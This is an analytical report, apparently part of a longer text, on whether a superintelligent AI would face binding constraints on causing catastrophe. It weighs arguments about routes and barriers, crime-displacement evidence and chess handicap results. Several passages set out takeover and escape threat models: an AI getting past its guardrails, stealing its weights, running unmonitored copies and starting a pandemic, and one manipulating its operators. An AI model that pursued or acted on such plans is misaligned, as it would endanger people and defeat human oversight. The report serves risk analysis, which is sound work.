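# Whether a superintelligent AI would face binding constraints on the ways it could cause catastrophe

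## What would it mean for a constraint to bind?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Wikipedia). A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. People who worry about superintelligence fear that its goals might clash with human survival or human control, but they disagree about what could stop it. Some argue that very little could, because an AI blocked from one way of causing catastrophe would take another, perhaps one that nobody had thought of. Others reply that every way of causing catastrophe requires time, physical means, resources and secrecy, which intelligence does not automatically provide.

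This disagreement is partly about facts about laboratories, factories and computer networks, and partly over what should count as a constraint, since a real obstacle can still make no difference to the outcome.

### Routes, barriers and endpoints

A route is a distinct sequence of actions by which an AI could cause a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps such sequences from a hazard (a model with dangerous abilities) through an event to the resulting harm. A barrier is anything that blocks one route or makes it less likely to succeed, such as a security check at a laboratory. Substitution means that the AI switches to another route when it meets a barrier. An actuator is any means of acting on the physical world, such as a robot, a laboratory machine, or a person following instructions. An AI is software, so it needs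 an actuator to do anything outside computers.

The first powerful AI systems may well fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. An early transformative system is an AI that can greatly change research and the economy but is not yet superintelligent. A limit that constrains such a system may not constrain its successors.

"Catastrophe" also needs to be split into three endpoints. The first is mass casualties, on the scale of the several million deaths that Chin uses as the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The second is takeover, in which an AI gains control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not humans survive. The third is extinction, the death of every human. An AI could kill millions without gaining control over anyone, or take control without killing anyone, so these endpoints are not successive steps.

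Much disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between the endpoints. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer argued that wiping out humanity would not be easy. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI already in control would be in no hurry. Both could be right, since extinction may be very hard for an AI to cause while it faces resistance and much easier once it has taken control.

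*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes an AI that first gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world completely, and only then uses it to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of analysis that losing control of the AI is not itself a catastrophe, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. Under this assumption, a constraint that only stopped the AI from killing people after it took control would fully protect against catastrophe, but it would not protect against the disaster that concerns someone who thinks irreversible loss of control is catastrophic in itself.

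### What "binding" means

The term "binding" comes from mathematical optimisation, the search for the best option within a set of limits. A constraint binds if relaxing it would change the best achievable outcome, and is slack otherwise.

A tutorial from MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example of a workshop that makes a profit of 30 shekels on a pack of slingshot kits and 50 on a pack of stone shields. A pack of kits takes two days of gathering stones and one of smoothing them, while a pack of shields takes three days of gathering and two of smoothing. Each pack takes a day to deliver. The workshop has ten days for gathering, six for smoothing and five for delivery, and it can sell at most four packs of kits and three of shields. Its best plan is to make two packs of each, for a profit of 160 shekels. With an eleventh day of gathering it could make four packs of kits and one of shields and earn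 170, so gathering time binds. Delivery time does not bind, because the best plan uses only four of the five days and a sixth would earn nothing. A twelfth day of gathering would also earn nothing, because the workshop would already be selling as many kits as it can, so the limit on kit sales would bind instead of gathering time.

Like the workshop owner, an AI trying to cause a catastrophe chooses the best plan available to it, while its opponents try to tighten the limits. If opponents take away one of the owner's delivery days, his profit doesn't change, because that day was idle. If they take away two, he switches to making three packs of shields and no kits, and still earns 150. Delivery now binds in the mathematician's sense, and he has lost about 6% of his profit.

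In this report, a constraint binds if it makes catastrophe much less likely, or much later, even after the AI has switched to its best remaining route. This is stricter than the mathematical sense, in which a limit that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 89% to 87% would bind even though the reduction is too small to be reassuring. Because the AI may switch routes, a barrier can't be judged by how thoroughly it blocks a single one.

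Economists who study poor countries want to remove constraints rather than impose them, but they face the same problem, which is that the apparent size of a constraint is a poor guide to its effect. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) points out that a country may gain almost nothing by abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing if a lack of demand for investment is holding back growth.

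### Preventing, delaying and raising the cost

Some constraints prevent an outcome, in the sense that they bring its probability close to zero. Others only delay it. A delay is very valuable if people use the time to discover the plan or build defences, but it has little value if nobody knows that anything is under way. Other constraints make the outcome harder to achieve, because the AI must spend more money or effort or run a greater risk of exposure. These constraints stop an AI that cannot meet the extra demands, and they may deter one that can. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that taking over the universe would require far too many resources to be a sensible first step towards almost any human goal. She treats how much less an AI would need as an open empirical question.

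A limit binds only with respect to a particular endpoint, for systems at a particular level of capability, over a particular period. One example is AI's dependence on human labour. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk of AI takeover, proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. They would need robots to repair the power supply, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and construct the buildings that house them. An AI that killed everybody before reaching this point would lose the labour it needs to keep running.

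AI's dependence on people seems to prevent extinction, but only if the AI cares whether it outlasts its victims. It does not prevent takeover because, as Cotra says, AI systems might firmly control the world while people still did key physical work for them. The limit applies to systems that lack the infrastructure to sustain themselves, however intelligent they are. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, and she doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. These are one forecaster's guesses, but if she is right, AI's need for people is an important constraint that will last about a decade.

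The level of capability also needs to be specified carefully. Grace suggests that AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems equal to a million present-day human civilisations probably could. Most of the proposed limits stop binding somewhere between these two levels, though not necessarily at the same point.

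### Ten routes and one shared requirement

An example with invented numbers shows why the two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same barrier. Suppose an AI tries ten routes to some endpoint, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%.

| Situation | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
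|---|---|
| Ten routes open | 89% |
| Nine routes open | 87% |
| Five routes open | 67% |
| One route open | 20% |
| Ten routes open, all needing one thing that the AI obtains with 10% probability | 9% |

This example is a simple version of the pessimists' argument. Blocking one route completely lowers the AI's chance of success by less than three percentage points (from 89.3% to 86.6% before rounding). Blocking half the routes, which might take enormous effort, still leaves it with a two-in-three chance.

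The last row shows the optimists' case, in which every route depends on a shared requirement, so denying it affects all of them at once. If the AI has only a 10% chance of meeting that requirement, the chance that at least one route succeeds falls from 89% to about 9%. Blocking nine of the ten routes completely would achieve less, because the remaining route would still have a 20% chance of success. To get the same result by weakening the routes separately, defenders would have to cut each one's chance from 20% to slightly under 1%.

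Safety engineers use a standard diagram for this called a fault tree. The analyst writes the disaster at the top and works down through the events that could produce it, joining them with OR gates where any one would be enough and AND gates where all must happen together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first large study of this kind dealt with nuclear reactors and appeared in 1975. The analyst looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the disaster, and each route corresponds to one of these. A barrier interferes with one minimal cut set, while a shared requirement is an event that appears in all of them.

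Barrett and Baum built a fault tree for superintelligence, which they imagine arising from a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself. Near the top stand six conditions, all of them necessary for catastrophe:

- superintelligence by this means is possible;
- somebody builds the seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
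- nothing deters it from acting on them.

In the model, the catastrophe does not happen if any one of these conditions is missing, so they are shared requirements in the strict sense. But the superintelligence in the tree gains its decisive advantage once containment fails, and no separate condition at that level requires it to find the time, equipment and money as well. The argument about binding constraints is ultimately about whether such a condition belongs there.

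How much a shared requirement limits the total risk depends on how complete the list of routes is. Jackson and colleagues warn that classical fault-tree methods assume analysts can identify the ways of failing in advance, and they consider this a poor fit for AI systems working in open-ended environments. If an eleventh route that doesn't depend on the shared requirement is added to the ten, with the usual 20% chance, the total rises from 9% to about 27%. The claim that a superintelligence would find routes people cannot foresee is therefore important.

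The example makes three further assumptions, none of them safe. The first is that the routes are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another succeeds. Jackson and colleagues criticise simpler risk models for the same assumption. If all ten routes depended entirely on, say, the AI's ability to deceive the same few people, they would succeed or fail together. The overall chance would then be 20%, and blocking nine of the routes would not change it. The assumption fails once we consider how long experiments and construction take, or where an AI would get physical labour, money and computers, because many routes share these needs.

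The example also assumes that the AI tries every route. An AI with few resources might manage only one attempt, with a 20% chance of success. Blocking one route in ten would not change that chance, because the AI would pick another route. Barriers then look even less useful than before, although the danger is much smaller. The assumption that the AI tries every route does not apply to the questions of whether intelligence can make up for a weak starting position and what early transformative systems could do.

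Finally, the calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't reduce the AI's chance of succeeding later. In reality, a failed attempt might expose the AI and prevent further ones, though whether people would detect and stop it in time is a separate question. The 20% figure also depends on which outcome is being measured, because a route with a 20% chance of producing a takeover may have a far smaller chance of killing everybody.

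### Four proposed constraints

People who think a superintelligence would face binding constraints mainly cite four. The first is physical time, since experiments, construction and production take time, and faster thinking can shorten them only so far. The second is actuators and resources, since an AI needs ways to act physically, money and computers, all of which initially belong to people. The third is detection. How much it constrains an AI depends on the detection lag, the time between a harmful action and its discovery by someone able to respond. The fourth is the limits of early systems, which may have few workable routes to catastrophe and so give people a chance to prepare before stronger systems exist.

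## Why expect a superintelligence to get around any single barrier?

The best-known version of the pessimists' argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He made it in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The argument is that there are many ways to do anything large in the real world, and a better planner considers more of them. People can block only the routes they foresee, so when they block one, an AI that still has the same goal will take another.

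### The argument step by step

In tic-tac-toe, a person can work through every possible game, so even the most intelligent player can only draw against somebody who knows the basic strategy. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable for a novice, although he does know that it won't knock over the board.

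The real world is much richer than chess, and every game takes place within it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The example is silly, but people who build a barrier may similarly block every move within the game as they understand it and still leave moves open outside it.

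A better planner will also make plans that its opponents can't predict. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making the same moves. *AGI Ruin* also cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go suits such a program unusually well, because the program has the exact rules and losing a practice game does no harm.

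People would not understand some of a superintelligence's plans even if they saw them in advance. The LessWrong article *Strong uncontainability* describes asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool their houses. He might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. He wouldn't expect one to work even if he saw the blueprint, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature he doesn't know about. An AI whose best plans depend on facts unknown to its opponents is "strongly" uncontainable. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely where plans involve the human mind, because people understand it poorly and it is subject to oddities such as optical illusions and hypnosis. He concludes in *AGI Ruin* that people can confine only relatively weak AIs, since the human operators are not secure systems.

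In *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and they answer readers who ask how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anybody. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) says they compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They cite strategies that nobody can anticipate, the speed of computer chips, larger memories and an AI's ability to copy itself in minutes.

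The last step, in which a blocked plan moves elsewhere, comes from a problem in designing an AI's goals. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes programmers who build an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies with the garbage, but as it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each time the programmers widen the ban, the AI settles on the most similar option still allowed. Eventually it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

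This pattern depends on three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that its reasons for choosing the banned option also favour similar options. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all of those options. And the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value, or they could forbid everything bad in one instruction.

One commenter on the article objected that sensible developers would never build a system that maximises an explicit goal subject to a list of ad hoc penalties. The author replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich domain even if their designers started with a different approach. A contributor to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong discussion, observed that the engineers who patch today's chatbots understand them well enough to write fairly general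 patches. This reassurance about present systems applies less to systems that their engineers understand poorly.

The same reasoning applies to barriers outside the AI. A locked laboratory limits what an AI can do but doesn't change its goal, so the AI still has reason to use whichever routes remain open. Here the defenders know what they want to prevent, but they don't have a complete list of the ways it could happen.

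Defenders have an advantage, though, that the heroin story leaves out. In the story, the AI always has the means to carry out its next idea. Drugs, laboratories, hired helpers and advertising are all available, and the penalties are the only obstacle. Outside the story, the next-best route might require far more resources than the first, or equipment that the AI doesn't have.

Arbital recommends listing the strategies an AI may use rather than the ones it may not, because a list of permitted strategies excludes even those that nobody has thought of. Defenders get the same advantage when they deny an AI something that multiple routes to catastrophe require, because this blocks every route that needs it, including ones they didn't foresee.

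### Why refuting a scenario does not refute the conclusion

When Yudkowsky explains how an AI would kill everyone, he usually talks about nanotechnology, meaning machines too small to see. In *AGI Ruin*, a superintelligence uses an internet connection and one unwitting human helper to get a first microscopic factory made. The factory builds self-copying machines, which spread through the atmosphere and then kill everybody at once. (How long such machines would take to develop, if they are possible at all, is a question about physical time.) The book tells a longer story about an AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets past its safety guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories.

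Neither story is a forecast. To predict the AI's actual plan, a person would have to be as good at planning as the AI, just as predicting Deep Blue's moves would require being as good at chess. Humans can only describe plans that a human could think of, and a superintelligence would have those plans available along with better ones. A chemist who shows that the nanotechnology won't work has therefore ruled out only one of an unknown number of plans.

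This defence is sound if the scenario is only an illustration. But Yudkowsky also calls nanotechnology a lower bound on what an AI could do, and says this lower bound is enough to make his point. A lower bound can support his point only if it is correct. If the scenario were wrong, the general argument about rich domains would still stand, but without its worked example.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a failed scenario should count as evidence. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether workable routes to extinction are plentiful or scarce. If they are scarce, one in twenty proposed scenarios would survive expert scrutiny. If they are plentiful, perhaps half would, or perhaps only one in ten if people are bad at finding the routes that work. The table gives the probability that routes are plentiful after various results, assuming that each scenario survives or fails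 independently.

| Result of expert scrutiny | If half would survive | If one in ten would survive |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario proposed, and it survives | 91% | 67% |
| One scenario proposed, and it fails | 34% | 49% |
| Five scenarios proposed, and all fail | 4% | 43% |

On the first assumption, refuting one scenario leaves the matter open, as Yudkowsky would say, but refuting five nearly settles it. On the second, even five refutations hardly matter. The more firmly pessimists believe that people can't imagine the real routes to catastrophe, the less the failure of imaginable routes counts against their view. But a scenario that survives scrutiny then also supports their view less (67% rather than 91%).

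### What could count against the argument?

The argument becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders respond to every blocked route by appealing to an unknown one, without saying how capable the AI is, what it starts with or how long it has. People can't inspect a route nobody has imagined, but they can rule out routes without listing them, and the pessimists' own literature discusses some ways to do this.

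One way to be confident that no agent could do something is to show that the whole domain is well understood. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. Scientists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they follow from the behaviour of molecules, so we can be confident that no agent could do this, however intelligent. That conclusion covers every recipe, including those nobody has tried. The article also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilisations even though the universe seems to have room for many. Their absence would be harder to explain if a sufficiently advanced mind could find a way to travel faster than light. This is weak evidence, as the article acknowledges, and a superintelligence wouldn't need to travel faster than light to take over the Earth.

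People have sometimes been wrong about such limits. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He has heard this less often since the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The critics had mistaken a very difficult calculation for an impossible one. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust limits based on a problem's difficulty, but not those based on well-tested physical laws, such as the one about lead and gold.

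Defenders could also try to narrow the AI's domain. *Strong uncontainability* raises the question of how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, of having contained an AI inside a sealed computer with no rich way to communicate with people. The article gives 20% and 80% as possible answers but doesn't choose between them. A pessimist who answered 80% would concede that at least one kind of barrier usually works, though an AI that can't communicate much would be of limited use.

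Researchers could also test the argument by giving increasingly capable systems a goal, blocking the obvious ways of achieving it, and counting how often each system finds another. If the success rate stopped rising with capability, this would be evidence against the argument. However, *AGI Ruin* predicts that some options will become available only at high levels of intelligence, so such a result from weaker systems should reduce confidence in the argument without refuting it. It would reduce confidence more if pessimists had said beforehand what results they expected.

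### A route that exists and a route the AI can take

People often conflate the claim that an unforeseen route to catastrophe exists with the claim that a particular AI can find such a route with the information it has and follow it from where it starts. The argument from a rich option space strongly supports the first claim, because it would be surprising if people had already thought of every possible way to cause a disaster. It doesn't establish the second, because a route can exist for centuries before anybody is in a position to take it.

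A modern engineer sent back to the 10th century would know a workable way to cool a house that none of her hosts could have imagined. She still couldn't build an air conditioner for many years, because nobody could supply her with a compressor, a motor or electricity. *Strong uncontainability* points out that the people of both the 10th and 20th centuries were biologically *Homo sapiens*, and takes this as a sign that even a modest cognitive advantage can have huge effects. But the 20th century had air conditioners because of a thousand years of accumulated experiments and industry, not greater natural intelligence. The example leaves open how much of that experimentation and industry an AI could replace by thinking harder.

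In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky separately claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would not find it difficult to reach overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. An internet connection would count as such a channel. His conclusion needs this claim, which does not follow from the existence of unforeseen routes. He supports it with the nanotechnology scenario, in which an AI gets from an email to a factory in a few steps. Refuting that scenario would therefore weaken this claim more than the general claim that unforeseen routes exist.

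Another of Yudkowsky's remarks in the essay weakens his case. He says that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at an act as drastic as destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, because people will notice. He is explaining why developers can't train an AI for such a task by trial and error, but a hostile AI would have the same difficulty. Its plan would have to work within its first few attempts, even though it would know the world mostly from reading.

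Kraus makes a similar objection to the Sable story. Intelligence isn't the same as power, he writes, and each obstacle Sable overcomes is a place where people could make its task harder. More cautious researchers might have noticed the warning signs, better security at AI companies might have kept the weights from being stolen, and better security at laboratories might have prevented the pandemic. A pessimist could reply that each of these is still only a single barrier, and that the real AI would do something else.

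Who is right depends on whether the AI has a fallback at each step. Kraus's summary of the story contains seven steps up to the microscopic factories. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the whole plan would succeed 48% of the time. If the AI also had a second, equally good and independent way to carry out each step, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole plan 93%, so a planner that always has an alternative can get through a long series of obstacles. But if one step had no alternative and only a 10% chance of success, the total would fall to about 9%, and better fallbacks elsewhere could raise it to at most 10%. Kraus's suggestions differ in how many alternatives they would remove. Securing biology laboratories would block one way of doing harm, whereas keeping an AI from stealing its weights would hinder every plan that relies on an unmonitored copy.

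### What people do when someone blocks them

The pattern that Arbital describes is familiar in law, where people often respond to a ban by doing the nearest thing that is still legal. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) is the best-known research on whether violent groups respond to barriers in a similar way. It used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, and a statistical model that relates each type of attack to past levels of the others and tests whether a new policy changed the numbers. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. When governments fortified their embassies, there were fewer sieges but, in the long run, more assassinations.

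In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explained this with ordinary economics. Terrorist groups, like businesses, have scarce resources, so when one kind of attack becomes more expensive they switch to similar kinds.

A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley tried to measure the size of the effect using five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, there were on average about 6 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Each change was statistically significant, but the combined effect on all attacks was not.

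The combined effect of the metal detectors wasn't statistically significant, meaning the reviewers couldn't distinguish it from zero, but this doesn't show that the detectors achieved nothing overall. Four of the five studies also used data from the same two decades, so they are not really independent. Public Safety Canada, the government department, published a summary of the research, which found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. Counting attacks may also miss changes in how harmful they are. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists switched from attacking buildings to attacking people, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

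The evidence on ordinary crime is less favourable to the pessimists. Criminologists call substitution "displacement", and they call the opposite effect, when crime also falls outside a measure's target, "diffusion of benefits". *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, and describes displacement as the exception rather than the rule. Of 572 checks for side effects, 146 (26%) found displacement and 152 (27%) found diffusion, according to the review's figures as reproduced in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. For instance, after banks tightened security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, with no sign of a move to other forms of robbery.

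According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each check gave evidence "consistent with" displacement, whatever its size, so these figures don't show that a quarter of the prevented crime moved elsewhere. In 13 studies that allowed the size to be estimated, movement to other places was, on average, smaller than the original reduction. Nearly half of the 572 checks were about crime moving from one place to another, which has little to do with an AI's choice of route. A change of tactics is a closer comparison, and the reviewers found evidence of it in 11 of 49 checks. Some displacement also goes unseen, for example when offenders move into internet fraud.

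Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, applied this criminological approach to airport metal detectors. They criticise the assumption that terrorists will inevitably switch to another kind of attack, and argue that whether terrorists switch often depends on the features of the incidents.

The 26% figure probably understates how often a superintelligence would switch to another method or target. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes displacement largely to motivation, familiarity with other methods and the availability of other targets. A casual shoplifter won't cross town because the local supermarket has improved its security, but career criminals and addicts are more likely to look for something else. Most offenders know only a few methods, and even determined ones need time to learn new ones. A superintelligence with a fixed goal would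 resemble the career criminal and would presumably learn much faster. Crime also falls in places the police never targeted, partly because offenders overestimate how far a security measure reaches, and a superintelligence would be less likely to make that mistake. Terrorists are a better guide than shoplifters because they pursue their aims for years.

But terrorists have an easier task than an AI that wants to take over the world. Many kinds of attack will intimidate a government, so a group that can't hijack an aeroplane has plenty of substitutes. An AI seeking takeover would need a substitute that also leads to takeover, and there may be far fewer of those. The terrorists also switched to methods, such as kidnapping, that were already well known in 1973. Their behaviour supports the claim that a blocked adversary uses its other options, but it is little evidence of whether a more intelligent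 one would discover options that nobody had imagined.

Metal detectors also left the terrorists with their weapons, money and members. A measure that took these away would have affected kidnappings and assassinations as well as hijackings. Enders and Sandler did examine one policy that wasn't aimed at a single type of attack, the Reagan administration's decision to "get tough". It led to two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, but they found no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. However, that policy relied heavily on punishment and retaliation, so its failure is weak evidence of what would have happened if the terrorists had lost the means to carry out any kind of attack.

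## Can greater intelligence make up for a weak starting position?

An AI planning a takeover would probably begin with far fewer resources than the people it had to defeat. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks this would be enough to stop it. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, from his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that even an AI 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people solve couldn't conquer the world.

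Hoel compares the superintelligence that worries people to Doctor Who, the television hero who can always think his way out of trouble because the writers make sure there is a way out. Real situations often don't have one. Hoel, who says he is out of practice at chess, could beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns by trading pieces until it had nothing left. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for a great human player to beat a superintelligence. The AI might think 100 times faster, but its side of the game would still run at normal speed. An AI trying to conquer the world alone would be like a StarCraft player who starts with a single drone when the opponent's bases already cover the map.

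It is hard to deny that some positions are lost however well they are played, but it is less clear that an AI would start in one. Hoel also claims only that no strategy could "consistently" win, and a commenter on the essay objected that the claim depends heavily on that word. Few people would be reassured by a 5% chance of an irreversible takeover, even though an AI with those odds wouldn't win consistently.

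### Chess without a queen

Hoel's chess example can be tested, because players have long evened up unequal games by removing some of the stronger side's pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, tried this against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. titotal is a casual player rated about 1100 and Stockfish is rated about 3550, so titotal's chance of winning on equal terms would be about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without its bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it won about 20 games before titotal drew one, and titotal took about 30 more to win one. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

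Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, so it is not designed to play with missing pieces against fallible humans. Volunteers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to do this. A contributor to the TalkChess forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* explains that these versions choose the trickiest move instead of the strongest and avoid the piece trades that titotal relied on.

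Their results are much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Leela easily won an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman while playing without one of its knights. The best previous record by a program at this handicap and speed was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters. In November 2025, strong players played Leela for prize money at a Jerusalem chess club, mostly with Leela missing a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares these games with Leela's earlier fast online games against some of the world's best grandmasters.

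| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 (average rating 2714) | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters (average rating 2166) | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
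| Queen, with the human missing a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong (blitz rating over 2700) | 14 points to Xiong's 20 |

The last row comes from a public challenge that grandmaster Larry Kaufman described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman, who runs the handicap programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he gave the humans an extra second per move. Xiong won the prize after several more days and over 400 games at the slower speed, and nobody else had scored half by then.

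Leela is still formidable in fast games when it starts without its queen against a human with all their pieces. Kaufman wrote in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, another TalkChess discussion, that the best human record against it in "bullet" games, which usually last about a minute per player, was almost 35%.

These results support Hoel's claim that some positions are lost. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 normal games of chess beat Leela within about ten attempts when it was missing both bishops and both knights. But the results also show that people are bad at judging which positions are lost. titotal had found a grandmaster who scored 80% against an earlier program that was missing a knight, and Leela has since reversed that result. If experts misjudged this in a game people have studied for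 centuries, nobody should be very confident that an AI's position in the real world would be hopeless.

The time available to the humans mattered more than the size of the handicap. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones, a difference of almost 600 points. A player rated 600 points below an opponent would score only about 3% on average. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2600 when it lacks a knight and about 2400 when it lacks a rook, a difference of only about 200 points. If conflicts with an AI are at all similar, giving people time to think could help more than taking away some of the AI's resources.

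An advantage also helps a skilled side more than an unskilled one. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old, who often loses pieces by accident. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% or more. People have a much larger advantage over an AI than a rook, but they would still have to use it competently.

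The online figures may overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning regularly lose interest or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. It also suggests that Leela's quick replies encourage opponents to play too fast. The Jerusalem games avoid most of these problems, but only 31 of them were played at rook odds.

### Where chess misleads

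In chess, both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, and neither can invent a new piece or win over the opponent's pieces. titotal points out that the real world has secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But the gap in resources could also be much larger than in chess. A side without its queen has 30 points of material against 39 by the usual count, whereas a rogue AI discovered early might face every army in the world while relying on people for its electricity and computers. titotal adds that intelligence would be little help against a missile already heading for the AI's servers.

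StarCraft is more like a war, but Hoel offers only his opinion about what a 30-second delay would do. A reader of titotal's post countered that strategy games often give their computer opponents extra resources at the hardest settings, and skilled humans beat them anyway. Skill does overcome resources in these cases, though it is human skill.

Leela also benefits from practice. It was trained with a model of how people play, and by December 2025 its handicap versions had played more than a million games. An AI trying to take over would get only a few attempts. It might rehearse against simulated people, but it couldn't be sure that real people would respond the same way.

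Finally, the chess players had to play without help. Kaufman would have refused the prize to anyone he suspected of consulting a chess program, but people could use AI against a hostile AI.

### Strategy in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that somebody may build an AI that far outperforms today's humans and pursues goals over many years. But they argue that this "long-term" AI would have to compete with people who use "short-term" AIs, which do jobs that others can check when they are finished, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. The long-term AI would win only if planning further ahead gave it a large advantage over those people.

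They doubt that greater intelligence would make up for a weak starting position. More computing power greatly improves predictions about next week but helps less with predictions about the next decade, because small uncertainties and the choices of many other people accumulate. Beyond some point, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. A chess program can sacrifice its queen for an advantage 20 moves later because the rules fix exactly what each piece can do. A company that gave up its best product for a later advantage would depend on customers, competitors and regulators behaving as planned.

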